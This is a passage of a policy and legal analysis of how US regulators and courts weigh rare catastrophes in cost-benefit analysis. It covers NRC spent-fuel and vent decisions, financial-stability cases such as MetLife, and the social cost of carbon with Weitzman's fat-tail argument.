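Reactors keep used fuel in deep pools of water, and many pools now hold far more than their designers intended. If an earthquake drained a pool, the fuel could overheat and catch fire, spreading radioactive cesium over a wide area. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff considered making plants move all fuel older than five years into dry casks. Moving the fuel would reduce the harm from a fire but not the chance of one starting.

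The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Correction Notice* (2013) contains the main figures. For 31 pools at boiling-water reactors, including the designs most like Fukushima's, the staff estimated the frequency of a release as follows:

| Cause | Events per million years | Chance of a leak that uncovers the fuel | Chance that air can't cool the fuel | Releases per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
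| Severe earthquake | 16.5 | 10% | 8% | 0.14 |
| Very severe earthquake | 4.9 | 100% | 100% | 4.90 |
| Other causes | | | | 0.44 |
| Total | | | | 5.47 |

The total frequency of releases was about 1 in 183,000 a year for each pool. Moving the older fuel would have avoided an expected 1,740 person-rem per pool, worth $1.6 million at $2,000 per person-rem and a 7% discount rate. Avoided property damage was worth another $5.4 million. The total benefit was about $7 million, against a cost of $52 million, mostly for buying and loading the casks. Moving the fuel would have broken even only if releases were more than seven times as frequent, at about 1 in 25,000 a year.

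The National Academies' *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks* reviewed a companion study of one Pennsylvania plant. If operators failed to restore cooling, a release from a full pool would displace an average of 4.1 million people, compared with 81,000 if they had already removed the older fuel. Fukushima displaced about 88,000. But the staff put the frequency of such a release after the earthquake they studied at about 1 in 8 million a year. Multiplying 4.1 million by that frequency gives an expected 0.49 displaced people a year, or about one every two years.

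The National Academies committee recommended that the NRC show frequencies and consequences separately as well as multiplied together. That seems right. The 0.49 is the correct input for an expected-value calculation, but commissioners who saw only that number wouldn't know they were deciding about the evacuation of millions of people.

In May 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners voted 4–1 against requiring faster transfer of spent nuclear fuel to dry casks (Dillon 2014, *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks*).

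### What the calculation left out

The staff's base case counted harm only within 50 miles of the plant, although radioactive smoke can travel much farther. They tested the effect of removing that limit and doubling the price of radiation to $4,000 per person-rem. They also produced low and high estimates by changing several assumptions about the accident itself. For the same 31 pools, the net benefit per pool was:

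| | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | −$52 million | −$55 million | −$53 million |
| Base case | −$45 million | −$45 million | −$41 million |
| Base case, no 50-mile limit, $4,000 per person-rem | −$15 million | +$0.2 million | +$9.5 million |
| High estimate | +$21 million | +$54 million | +$70 million |
| High estimate, no 50-mile limit, $4,000 per person-rem | +$506 million | +$779 million | +$880 million |

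If the analysis counts distant harm and uses the higher price, the precaution fails at a 7% discount rate and breaks even at 3%, the two rates in the 2003 version of Circular A-4. A staff member formally dissented, arguing that the base case should have included distant harm and the higher price. The 50-mile limit is hard to defend as an estimate of total harm because it leaves out harm to people who live farther away.

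The staff's best reply was that their base case was already pessimistic about the accident. They assumed, for instance, that every very severe earthquake would drain these pools and that air could never cool the fuel afterwards. The committee accepted that such assumptions are common in safety work, but pointed out that using them makes the uncertainty in the result hard to state. The staff had also mostly changed one assumption at a time, which can hide what happens when several are wrong together.

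The staff left out sabotage, reasoning that security rules already dealt with it. The committee called this inconsistent, because the staff had assumed that plants might fail to carry out the *safety* measures the NRC required. A saboteur could also choose the weeks when the fuel is hottest, whereas an earthquake strikes at random. The staff also did not count anxiety, depression and the breakup of communities, which the committee considered a major and perhaps dominant effect of accidents that contaminate land. The committee cited an estimate that compensating Ukrainians for Chernobyl's effect on their satisfaction with life would cost about 6% of national income.

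The staff also gave great weight to a screening test based on individual risk. The NRC's goal is to keep the yearly risk of fatal cancer from an accident below 2 in a million for people living within ten miles. The staff estimated this risk at 0.015 in a million, largely because the authorities would evacuate people before they received large doses. Like the EPA's cancer threshold for power plants, the test doesn't measure the size of the disaster, so a plant can pass even if millions of people would lose their homes, as long as everyone leaves in time.

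### Filtered vents and the role of judgment

The NRC's staff did not always follow the numbers. In 2012 they considered two changes to the same kinds of boiling-water reactor. One was a stronger vent that could release pressure during a severe accident, and the other was a vent with a filter to trap radioactive particles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Options* gives these figures per reactor:

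| | Stronger vent | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' health | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Property off the site | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Property on the site | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefit | $777,000 | $1.3 million |
| Total cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |

The filter would have failed the cost-benefit test even if accidents were ten times as frequent as the staff assumed. The staff still recommended it, citing the uncertainty of the estimates, these reactors' weak containment structures and the use of filters abroad. In March 2013 a majority of the commissioners rejected that advice, as the campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2014) recounts with disapproval, and required the stronger vent without the filter.

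The stronger vent had also failed the test, since its measured benefits were only 38% of its cost, compared with 8% for the filter. The result fits Judge Smith's view in the asbestos case that unquantified benefits can decide only close calls. Reasonable people could accept a $1.25 million shortfall in exchange for a more reliable containment. Accepting a shortfall of nearly $15 million per reactor would have required much more confidence that the estimated accident frequency was too low.

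### The price of radiation since 2022

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022) raised the conversion factor from $2,000 to $5,200 per person-rem. The NRC calculated the new figure by multiplying a value of a statistical life of $9.0 million by a 5.8-in-10,000 risk of fatal cancer per person-rem. With the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million, the same formula would give about $8,200.

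If the analysis had used $5,200 and included harm beyond 50 miles, moving the spent fuel from the 31 pools would have passed the cost-benefit test by roughly $9 million per pool at a 3% discount rate and failed by about the same amount at 7%. The 2014 decision therefore depended heavily on an old price and a high discount rate, as well as on the low probability of a fire.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on reforming the NRC. The order criticized the agency for guarding against very remote risks with too little regard for the costs, and told it to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model. This model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small, so a thousandth of a rem to each of 1,000 people does as much harm as one rem to a single person.

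Abandoning that model could change the results more than another revision of the price. Much of the dose from a spent-fuel fire would come from years of low exposure after people returned home. If the NRC treated low doses as harmless, much of the estimated health benefit would disappear. The change might also let people return to more contaminated land, which would reduce the estimated property damage. Scientists disagree about the effects of low doses, so the NRC would need to support the change with evidence as well as policy reasons. OIRA can now examine that evidence too, because the 2025 order on independent agencies covers the NRC.

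### When an agency may ignore a small probability

Courts have rarely examined how the NRC multiplies probability by consequence. Most of their decisions on rare nuclear disasters concern the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement before a major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a reactor. In these cases the NRC usually argues that a danger is too small to study.

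The NRC won the leading case. It had adopted a table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of nuclear fuel, to be used in licensing reactors. The table assumed that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. A lawyer defending it told the Supreme Court that even if groundwater entered the repository, the most exposed person would receive only about as much radiation as from natural sources. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for all eight participating justices, upheld the assumption. The NRC had disclosed the uncertainties and designed the table as a whole to overstate the harm. O'Connor added that when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise, at the frontiers of science, a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

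Phillips-Robins (2022) observes in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that the Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. That describes *Baltimore Gas* fairly, but the same deference should protect a well-explained estimate above zero. An agency could cite the case to defend a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 if it had expertise in the subject and was as open about the uncertainty as the NRC was. A later administration could also cite the case to defend replacing that estimate with zero, though the NRC's zero was a single entry in an otherwise cautious table.

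Courts also let agencies leave "remote and speculative" effects out of an impact statement. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Third Circuit limited the NRC's use of this exception. The agency had licensed a plant near Philadelphia without studying design changes that would make a severe accident less harmful, relying on a general policy statement that existing plants were safe enough. The court held that the policy statement could not replace a study of the alternatives, partly because the harm from an accident depends on how many people live nearby. It also found that the NRC had not shown that severe accidents were too remote to consider. But it let the NRC leave out sabotage because the challengers had offered no workable way to estimate that risk.

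After the attacks of September 11, 2001, courts disagreed about whether the NRC had to consider the risk of terrorism. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the agency could not refuse outright to consider an attack on a planned storage site for spent fuel in California. The court reasoned that the NRC's heavy spending to protect plants from terrorists was inconsistent with calling an attack too speculative to consider. It added that the agency could study how an attack might happen and what it would do without a precise probability.

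In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in a case about renewing a reactor's license. It thought license renewal was too weakly connected to an air attack, because terrorists would be the immediate cause of the harm and the NRC doesn't control the airspace. On this view, the agency could leave an attack out of its analysis even if one was fairly likely. The court also noted that the NRC had already studied severe accidents and concluded that sabotage would do no worse damage.

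The Ninth Circuit's approach makes more sense for deciding what to study. A license puts dangerous material in a particular place, and the material is there whether an earthquake or an attacker releases it. The Third Circuit's concern about responsibility is stronger when an agency has no power to reduce the danger, but the NRC can require stronger buildings and better storage.

The D.C. Circuit gave the clearest explanation of how agencies must treat unlikely harms in *New York v. NRC* (2012). The NRC had concluded that plants could safely store spent fuel for sixty years after their licenses expired. It dismissed fires in the storage pools as very unlikely, without examining their consequences. The court held that an agency may skip the consequences only if the probability is so low that the event is remote and speculative. Otherwise, the agency must consider probability and consequences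 together, though it may still conclude that the combined risk is small. The NRC completed a broader study in 2014, again concluded that the risk was small, and won when its opponents sued again.

### Seven County and the difference between studying and justifying

In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to intervene much less in disputes over impact statements. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The D.C. Circuit had faulted regulators for not studying the effects of more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that an agency need not study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review. He added that courts should give agencies substantial deference on how much detail to include,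 and that an inadequate statement does not automatically require a court to cancel the project.

The decision overruled none of the nuclear cases, but it weakens some of them. The Third Circuit's view of terrorism now looks stronger, because Kavanaugh relied on the same line of precedents about remote causes. *New York* is easier to defend on this point, since a pool fire would be an effect of the licensed plant itself. But a court would now be more likely to accept the NRC's reason for studying such a fire only briefly. If the court found a mistake, it would still have to ask whether a fuller study might have changed the agency's decision.

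*Seven County* is much less helpful to an agency that wants to impose a costly precaution. Kavanaugh based his call for deference largely on the fact that the environmental statute requires agencies to study harm but not to prevent it. Under that statute, an agency may accept a danger it has studied properly. If an agency wants to make others pay to reduce a danger, *Michigan* requires it to explain why the reduction is worth the cost.

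A low probability also has a different effect in each kind of case. An agency with a duty to study a project's consequences need not consider those whose probability is low enough. A cost-benefit analysis has no such cutoff, and a lower probability reduces the benefit in proportion. Suppose the disaster in the $200 million example could result from a project that needed a federal permit. Given a loss of $1 trillion, even the industry's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year would probably be too high for the permitting agency to dismiss the disaster as remote and speculative. The safety rule would still fail a cost-benefit test using that estimate.

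## Financial crises: one rule upheld, one designation struck down

Regulators can't estimate the chance of a financial crisis the way the NRC does for a reactor accident, by working out how often each part fails. A crisis spreads because investors and lenders react to one another's losses, and nobody has a long record of those reactions. After the crash of 2008, two federal bodies tried to make another crash less likely without estimating how much their actions would help. In 2013, the D.C. Circuit upheld a Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rule that made some mutual funds register and report. In 2016, a federal district judge in Washington struck down the Financial Stability Oversight Council's decision to put the insurer MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision.

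### A benefit that nobody could measure

The CFTC regulates derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil. Anyone who runs a fund that trades certain derivatives must register with the agency, make disclosures to investors, keep records and file reports. In 2003 the CFTC effectively exempted mutual funds, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already oversaw. In 2012 it narrowed the exemption to funds that kept their derivatives trading below set limits, such as 5% of the portfolio's value, not counting genuine hedging.

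The CFTC explained that mutual funds were trading far more derivatives than in 2003, and that no reliable source showed how the funds used them. Better data would help regulators notice systemic risk, the danger that losses in one place will bring down the wider financial system. The agency didn't estimate how much less likely a crisis would become.

The CFTC's statute requires it to "consider the costs and benefits" of its actions and to evaluate them in light of five factors: the protection of market participants and the public, the efficiency and integrity of futures markets, price discovery, sound risk management, and other public interests. The mutual funds' trade association and the Chamber of Commerce sued, complaining among other things that the CFTC had put no precise number on the value of data in preventing future crises.

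Judge David Sentelle rejected the complaint in *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013). He wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable" and that the CFTC had met its duty by discussing the benefit in words. He added that when Congress wants a rigorous quantitative analysis, it makes that clear in the agency's statute.

The industry also argued that the CFTC should have gathered more market data before acting. Sentelle called this a catch-22, because the rule was the agency's way of getting the data. By the same reasoning, an agency that knows too little to estimate the probability of a disaster can begin by requiring companies to report, and its lack of data supports that requirement.

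A missing number also matters less for a reporting rule because reporting is cheap. If the rule cost $10 million a year and the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the rule would break even by cutting the yearly probability of disaster by 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the industry's 1 in 10,000 estimate of the whole risk. On the same estimate, the $200 million safety rule could not break even even if it eliminated the risk. Sentelle did not make this calculation, but it helps explain why his conclusion seems reasonable for a reporting rule and would be harder to accept for an expensive one.

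Sentelle was lenient about two other numbers. The CFTC had postponed some disclosure duties until it could match them to the SEC's, and he held that it didn't have to count the cost of duties it hadn't written yet. It would have to weigh those costs when it wrote the duties, and the funds could sue then. He also accepted the 5% limit, because an agency that has to set a threshold may rely on informed judgment, though it may not choose a number without any basis.

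### How far the tolerance extends

The D.C. Circuit has applied the same principle to more expensive rules. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), it reviewed a rule requiring companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. The SEC expected the rule to cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and at least $200 million a year afterwards, but couldn't say how much violence it would prevent. The court accepted this because Congress had ordered the SEC to write the rule and had already decided it was worth having. The judges did strike down one of the required disclosures on free-speech grounds.

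In *Lindeen v. SEC* (2016), the SEC had exempted some small share offerings from review by state regulators, and the court excused it from quantifying the cost to investors because it lacked the data to do so. An agency that defends a precaution by arguing that its benefits can't be measured should therefore expect a later administration to defend a repeal by making the same argument about costs.

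In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), an environmental group argued that the Interior Department should have put a dollar value on waiting for better information before leasing offshore areas for drilling, the option value described in Circular A-4. The D.C. Circuit let the department discuss this value in words because the methods for pricing it were still new, but indicated that ignoring a well-established method might have been irrational. By the same reasoning, an agency can't keep calling a disaster's probability unknowable once researchers have developed an accepted way to estimate it.

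### Two rules that failed

The SEC had a much worse record than the CFTC. In *Swaps Provisions of Dodd-Frank Act*, Berkovitz (2014), the CFTC's general counsel at the time, recalls that his agency significantly improved its cost-benefit analysis partly because the D.C. Circuit had overturned several SEC rules.

The best known of these cases is *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The SEC had required companies' voting materials to include board candidates nominated by shareholders who had held at least 3% of the shares for three years. By law, it had to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that the agency had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". It had neither estimated what companies would spend opposing unwelcome candidates nor claimed that an estimate was impossible. Evidence on the cost of earlier contests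 was readily available.

Ginsburg also found that the SEC had not properly considered whether existing regulation of mutual funds already provided some of the protection the SEC wanted. The industry made the same argument against the CFTC two years later. But Sentelle noted that the CFTC had reviewed the SEC's oversight, found gaps in it, and explained which information its new forms would add. Even if an agency doesn't quantify a rule's benefits, it must show what the rule adds to existing protection.

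In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring companies to disclose, once a quarter, their daily purchases of their own shares and the reasons for them. The SEC wanted to help investors recognize purchases that served executives' interests. It said it couldn't quantify many of the rule's effects with the data it had, but commenters had suggested ways to do so. Judge Jerry Smith, who had written the asbestos decision 32 years earlier, held that the SEC could choose its method of analysis but could not ignore those suggestions. The court gave the agency thirty days to fix the rule and vacated it in December when the SEC had not done so.

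Smith also found that the SEC had not shown improperly motivated purchases to be a real problem. That objection could be very damaging to a rule aimed at a disaster that has never happened, because the agency would have no past cases to offer.

Both SEC rules concerned routine events rather than rare catastrophes. Companies hold board elections every year and buy their own shares constantly, so courts could reasonably expect data. *Business Roundtable* doesn't require an agency to produce equally good data on a systemic collapse. It does suggest that the agency should quantify the ordinary parts of its analysis, especially compliance costs, and claim ignorance only about the parts that nobody can measure.

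### Why the council put MetLife under supervision

Distress at companies that were not banks, such as the insurer AIG and the investment firm Lehman Brothers, helped spread the 2008 crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which is chaired by the Treasury secretary and made up mostly of the heads of financial regulators. The council can designate a financial company for Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". A designated company faces tougher requirements, including on the capital it must hold to absorb losses.

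The council designated MetLife in December 2014 by a vote of 9–1, after meeting the company's representatives twelve times and receiving more than 21,000 pages from it. It had already designated AIG, Prudential and General Electric's finance arm. Its 341-page explanation described two ways MetLife's distress could spread. MetLife could fail to repay companies and investors it owed money, and it could depress market prices by selling assets in a hurry.

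MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). She found that the council had departed from its own guidance on both the likelihood of distress and the severity of the damage, and that it had wrongly refused to consider cost.

### Likelihood, severity and cost

In guidance published in 2012, the council sorted the statute's factors into six categories. It wrote that size, interconnectedness and the difficulty of replacing a company's services would help it judge the impact of the company's distress, and that heavy borrowing, a shortage of ready cash and light existing regulation would help it judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. When it designated MetLife, the council used all six categories to judge impact. It assumed that MetLife was already in distress and did not assess how likely that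 was.

The council insisted that it had not changed its approach. At oral argument, its lawyer added that if it had, it had given a reason, which was that the analysis MetLife wanted would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. Collyer thought the change was obvious. An agency that changes its policy needs good reasons, as in *Home Builders*, and the council couldn't give reasons for a change it denied making. The council lost on this point because it had said it would assess vulnerability and then did not. Collyer didn't hold that the statute required an estimate of likelihood.

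The guidance also defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of markets severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". The council listed what investors and companies could lose if MetLife failed, but did not estimate their probable losses. "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," Collyer wrote. For example, the council wrote that holders of $30.6 billion in one type of MetLife-backed security "could sustain losses". If they recovered 80 cents on the dollar, they would lose about $6 billion. The council also declined to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, the assets that creditors could seize, because selling it might push prices down elsewhere. That concern is sensible, but the council did not estimate the size of the effect either.

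The council had openly refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, arguing that the statute didn't require it to. The statute lists ten factors, none of which is cost, and adds "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate". Collyer relied on *Michigan*, decided nine months earlier, to read "appropriate" as including cost. She considered cost "risk-related" because billions of dollars in new expenses could make MetLife more likely to fail.

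The council argued that it could consider cost later because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the requirements that would apply to MetLife. Sentelle had accepted a similar argument from the CFTC. But the CFTC had weighed the costs of the duties it was imposing and postponed that analysis only for duties it had not finished writing, whereas the council had declared cost irrelevant to its decision. The council could have avoided the problem by estimating a range of costs from the requirements that large banks already faced.

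Collyer also wrote in a footnote that some D.C. Circuit decisions, including the CFTC case and *Home Builders*, might not survive *Michigan*. She doubted that an agency can ignore cost unless Congress says otherwise. That doubt doesn't affect Sentelle's point about immeasurable benefits, because the CFTC's statute already required the agency to consider both costs and benefits.

### Assuming the disaster

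The council appealed, and 23 law and finance professors supported it in the *Brief of Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation as Amici Curiae* (Barr, Metzger and Jackson, 2016). They pointed out that Congress had asked whether a company's distress "could pose" a threat, not whether it would or was likely to. On their reading, the council had to examine what would happen *if* MetLife got into trouble, because Congress wanted to bring dangerous companies under supervision before any problem appeared, when distress might still look unlikely.

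They also rejected the sharp division between vulnerability and impact. Heavy borrowing makes a company more likely to fail and its failure more harmful, as the council had acknowledged in its guidance. They argued that courts should defer to the council's reading of its own guidance, although the Supreme Court has since limited that kind of deference.

On severity, the professors argued that Collyer had asked for something impossible, because the council would have had to predict how millions of people would respond to MetLife's failure, and then to one another, in a nearly unlimited number of scenarios. They noted that even scholars who favor cost-benefit analysis of financial rules, such as Posner and Revesz, admitted that the methods did not yet exist. They also pointed out that the council had identified 65 money market funds, which investors treat almost like bank accounts, whose shares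 could fall below their fixed $1 price if MetLife defaulted. When that happened to one fund after Lehman's collapse, investors rushed to withdraw money from across the $3 trillion sector.

The professors are persuasive about the statute's words and about precision, but less so about leaving out probability altogether, because the answer to "what if" is only part of an expected value. Suppose an insurer has a 1-in-500 chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse has a 1-in-20 chance of causing a $5 trillion crisis. If the insurer collapses, the expected loss is $250 billion, which would seem to justify almost any precaution. Once the chance of collapse is included, the expected loss is $500 million a year. Supervision that halved that chance would be worth $250 million a year, so it would pass a cost-benefit test if it cost $200 million a year and fail if it cost $300 million.

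An agency can reasonably assume financial distress when deciding which companies could be dangerous. To decide whether supervision is worth its cost, it also needs to estimate how likely that distress is, even if the estimate is a wide range.

The professors had the better reading of the catch-all phrase, which lets the *council* decide which "risk-related" factors are appropriate. Collyer's argument that expense makes MetLife riskier would turn almost any cost into a risk factor. But the council would still have had trouble defending its refusal to consider cost. Even the dissenters in *Michigan* accepted a presumption that agencies must consider it, and nothing in the list of factors clearly rebuts that presumption.

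The D.C. Circuit never decided the appeal, because the council, under the Trump administration, settled with MetLife and dropped it in January 2018. Collyer's opinion still stands, but a district court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, who can follow it if they find it convincing.

### The council's guidance since 2019

The council has repeatedly changed its position on the issues in the MetLife case. It describes the changes in a proposal printed in the Federal Register (2026):

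| | Likelihood of distress | Cost-benefit analysis | Damage that counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Vulnerability is one part of the framework | No commitment | "Significant damage" to the economy |
| 2019 | Council will assess it | Benefits must justify costs | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | Removed | Removed | Events that could "substantially impair" the system's support for the economy |
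| 2026 proposal | Restored | Restored | "Severe damage" to the economy |

In the 2019 version, the council also said it would try to deal with risky activities across the whole market before singling out a company. It removed that preference in 2023 and now proposes to restore it.

The 2026 proposal handles probability sensibly. The council would try to quantify the likelihood of a company's distress, using measures such as how close its debts are to exceeding its assets. If it couldn't, it would use other evidence, including the history of companies that had failed. The likelihood would help it estimate the benefits of a designation, but because financial failures are hard to predict, it would not have to find that distress was "reasonably likely" before designating the company. This avoids the problem with Stevens's burden of proof in the benzene case.

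The council would estimate likelihood assuming that the economy was weak and the financial industry was already under stress. That is reasonable, since crises happen in such conditions, but it gives the probability under those conditions rather than a yearly probability. If a company has a 10% chance of failing in a severe downturn, and such downturns come once every twenty years, its yearly chance of failing in one is about 1 in 200. Using the 10% in a yearly cost-benefit analysis would overstate the benefit twentyfold.

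The proposal would also have the council treat obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as possible risks to financial stability, which could make designation harder. A precaution could then be treated as a source of risk as well as an expense. Consumer and environmental groups object in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous companies. The IAA, a trade group for investment advisers, supports the proposal and thinks designation should be a last resort.

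The council had not finished the new guidance by July 2026, when its members heard a presentation on the public comments, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026*. For the late September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes on a budget and the previous meeting's minutes, but none on the guidance. The 2023 version therefore appears to remain in force. If the council used it to designate a company without considering cost, the company would cite *MetLife*.

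### What separates the outcomes

| | Main burden | Why numbers were missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC registration rule | Registration and reports | No reliable data, which the rule would collect | Upheld |
| Conflict minerals rule | $3–4 billion at first | No data on effects abroad | Upheld on this point |
| *Business Roundtable* | Contested board elections | No reason given for the missing cost estimate | Struck down |
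| *MetLife* | Federal Reserve supervision | Likelihood "falsely precise", cost irrelevant | Struck down |
| *Chamber of Commerce* | Daily share-purchase data | Limited data, but no proper answer to suggested methods | Struck down |

The size of the burden doesn't explain these results. It fits the contrast between the CFTC rule and MetLife's designation, but the conflict minerals rule cost billions and survived, while a disclosure rule about share purchases failed. A heavy burden probably makes judges read the agency's explanation more carefully, and it also gives companies more reason to sue.

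The wording of the statute explains more. The SEC could defend the conflict minerals rule without measuring its benefits because Congress had already decided that the rule was worthwhile. By contrast, no statute ordered the council to designate MetLife. But the CFTC and the SEC had fairly similar statutory duties to "consider" economic effects, and the CFTC won while the SEC lost twice. Advocates of financial regulation such as Better Markets (2021) argue that courts should require cost-benefit analysis only when Congress clearly calls for it. Even if they are right, an agency whose statute only tells it to consider costs could still lose in court if it considered them badly.

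How each agency explained itself accounts for most of the remaining difference. The CFTC said what it didn't know, why it didn't know it, and how the rule would help. In *Business Roundtable* the SEC left out costs it could have estimated, and in *Chamber of Commerce* it didn't properly answer people who had proposed a method. The council had a reason for avoiding a precise probability, but it presented that reason as an interpretation of the statute and denied that its guidance had promised anything different.

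This limits how much an agency can gain from Sentelle's remark about the immeasurable. If the industry in the $200 million example submitted the method behind its estimate, the agency could no longer just say that nobody can measure the risk. It would have to show what was wrong with the method or produce its own estimate. A cautious agency would do this anyway, because opponents can often choose where to sue, and the Fifth Circuit has been less forgiving than the D.C. Circuit about missing numbers.

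An agency's guidance can impose obligations beyond those set by Congress. If the council had openly revised its 2012 guidance before designating MetLife, Collyer would have had little basis for requiring it to assess likelihood. The council's analysis of severity would still have been inadequate, because adding up exposures did not show that the economy would suffer serious damage. An agency that expects to regulate an unprecedented disaster should therefore be careful about promising to calculate its probability. It can instead promise to consider the available evidence on likelihood and to give a range where that evidence supports one.

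## Climate damage: pricing distant and uncertain harm

The courts in the financial cases excused agencies from measuring benefits that nobody could measure. For climate damage, federal agencies did use a measure from 2010 until early 2025, even though much of the damage lies more than a century away and the worst of it has never happened. This measure, the social cost of carbon, prices the damage from each additional ton of carbon dioxide. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reported that the government's central figure in the mid-2010s was roughly $40 a ton. Agencies multiplied the figure by the tons a rule would prevent, so at $40 a ton, a rule that prevented 10 million tons a year had climate benefits of $400 million a year.

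### From a ton of carbon to a price

Economists calculate the figure with models that join a simple climate to a simple world economy:

1. They project population, income and emissions over the next few centuries.
2. They convert emissions into warming. The key number is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.
3. They convert warming into lost income with a damage function, an equation that gives the loss at each temperature.
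4. They run the model again with a small extra pulse of emissions, discount the additional damage in each later year, and divide the total by the extra tons.

Since most of the inputs to the social cost of carbon are uncertain, analysts repeat the calculation thousands of times with different values and average the results. The social cost of carbon is therefore an expected value, and it reflects the chance of a catastrophe only to the extent that the models include one.

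The Obama administration's interagency working group used three models, which handled catastrophe in different ways. DICE, built by the economist William Nordhaus, added an allowance for catastrophic losses to a smooth damage function. PAGE included a growing chance of a sudden large loss once warming passed an uncertain threshold. FUND did not model catastrophe separately. In all three, the losses at high temperatures were mostly extrapolated. Few studies of climate impacts looked beyond 2.5°C of warming, as Nordhaus (2010) noted in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*.

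The working group also ruled out any climate sensitivity above 10°C. To show how high damages could be, it published the 95th percentile of its results alongside the averages. In the 2021 update, the 95th percentile was $152 a ton, about three times the $51 average at the same discount rate.

The official price has changed a great deal. For a ton emitted in 2020, the main figures were:

| | Discount rate | Harm counted | Price per ton |
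|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | 7% | United States only | About $1 |
| First Trump administration | 3% | United States only | About $7 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | 3% | Worldwide | $51 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | 2.5% | Worldwide | $76 |
| EPA, 2023 | 2.5% | Worldwide | $120 |
| EPA, 2023 | 2% | Worldwide | $190 |

President Trump's 2017 order disbanded the working group and told agencies to return to older White House guidance, which favored domestic effects and higher discount rates, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. At a 3% rate, leaving out harm abroad accounts for nearly all of the difference between $7 and $51.

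The rise from $51 to $190 came more from changes in discounting than from new evidence about damage. With the discount rate held at 2.5%, the EPA's newer projections of growth, warming and damage raised the price by 58%. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% raised it by about 140%. The comparison is rough, because the EPA also let its discount rate vary with economic growth. The 2023 models still omitted many possible tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and the EPA thought its figures were probably too low.

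### Weitzman's fat tails

An average over thousands of model runs can miss most of the expected harm if the tail of the distribution is bad enough. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change might be such a case. His argument depends on fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they grow larger.

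Weitzman began with 22 published studies of climate sensitivity, which together suggested a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 7°C, and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming could release from thawing soils, and settled on a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and said their crudeness was the point.

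Under his theorem, better data wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose future economic growth follows a bell curve, which has a thin tail, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Analysts have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, with few or no disasters among them, so they must allow for the chance that the curve is much wider than their estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a distribution with a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains fat after any finite number of them.

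In standard economic models, risk aversion means that a further loss hurts people more the poorer they become, with no upper limit. If the harm from a loss grows at least as fast as its probability shrinks, each further stretch of the tail adds at least as much to the expected harm as the one before, and the total is infinite.

Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that people keep only a tenth of their income, a 1-in-1,000 chance that they keep a hundredth, and so on, with each outcome ten times as severe and a tenth as likely. Let the elasticity from the 2023 version of Circular A-4 be 2 instead of 1.4, which makes the loss of welfare equal to 1 ÷ (share of income kept) − 1. The first outcome adds 1/100 × (10 − 1) = 0.09 to the expected loss of welfare, the second adds 1/1,000 × (100 − 1) = 0.099, and every later one adds about 0.1. The results depend on where the analyst stops:

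| Worst outcome counted | Its probability | Expected loss of income | Share of income worth giving up to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of income left | 1 in 100 | 0.9% | 8% |
| A hundredth left | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 16% |
| A thousandth left | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 22% |
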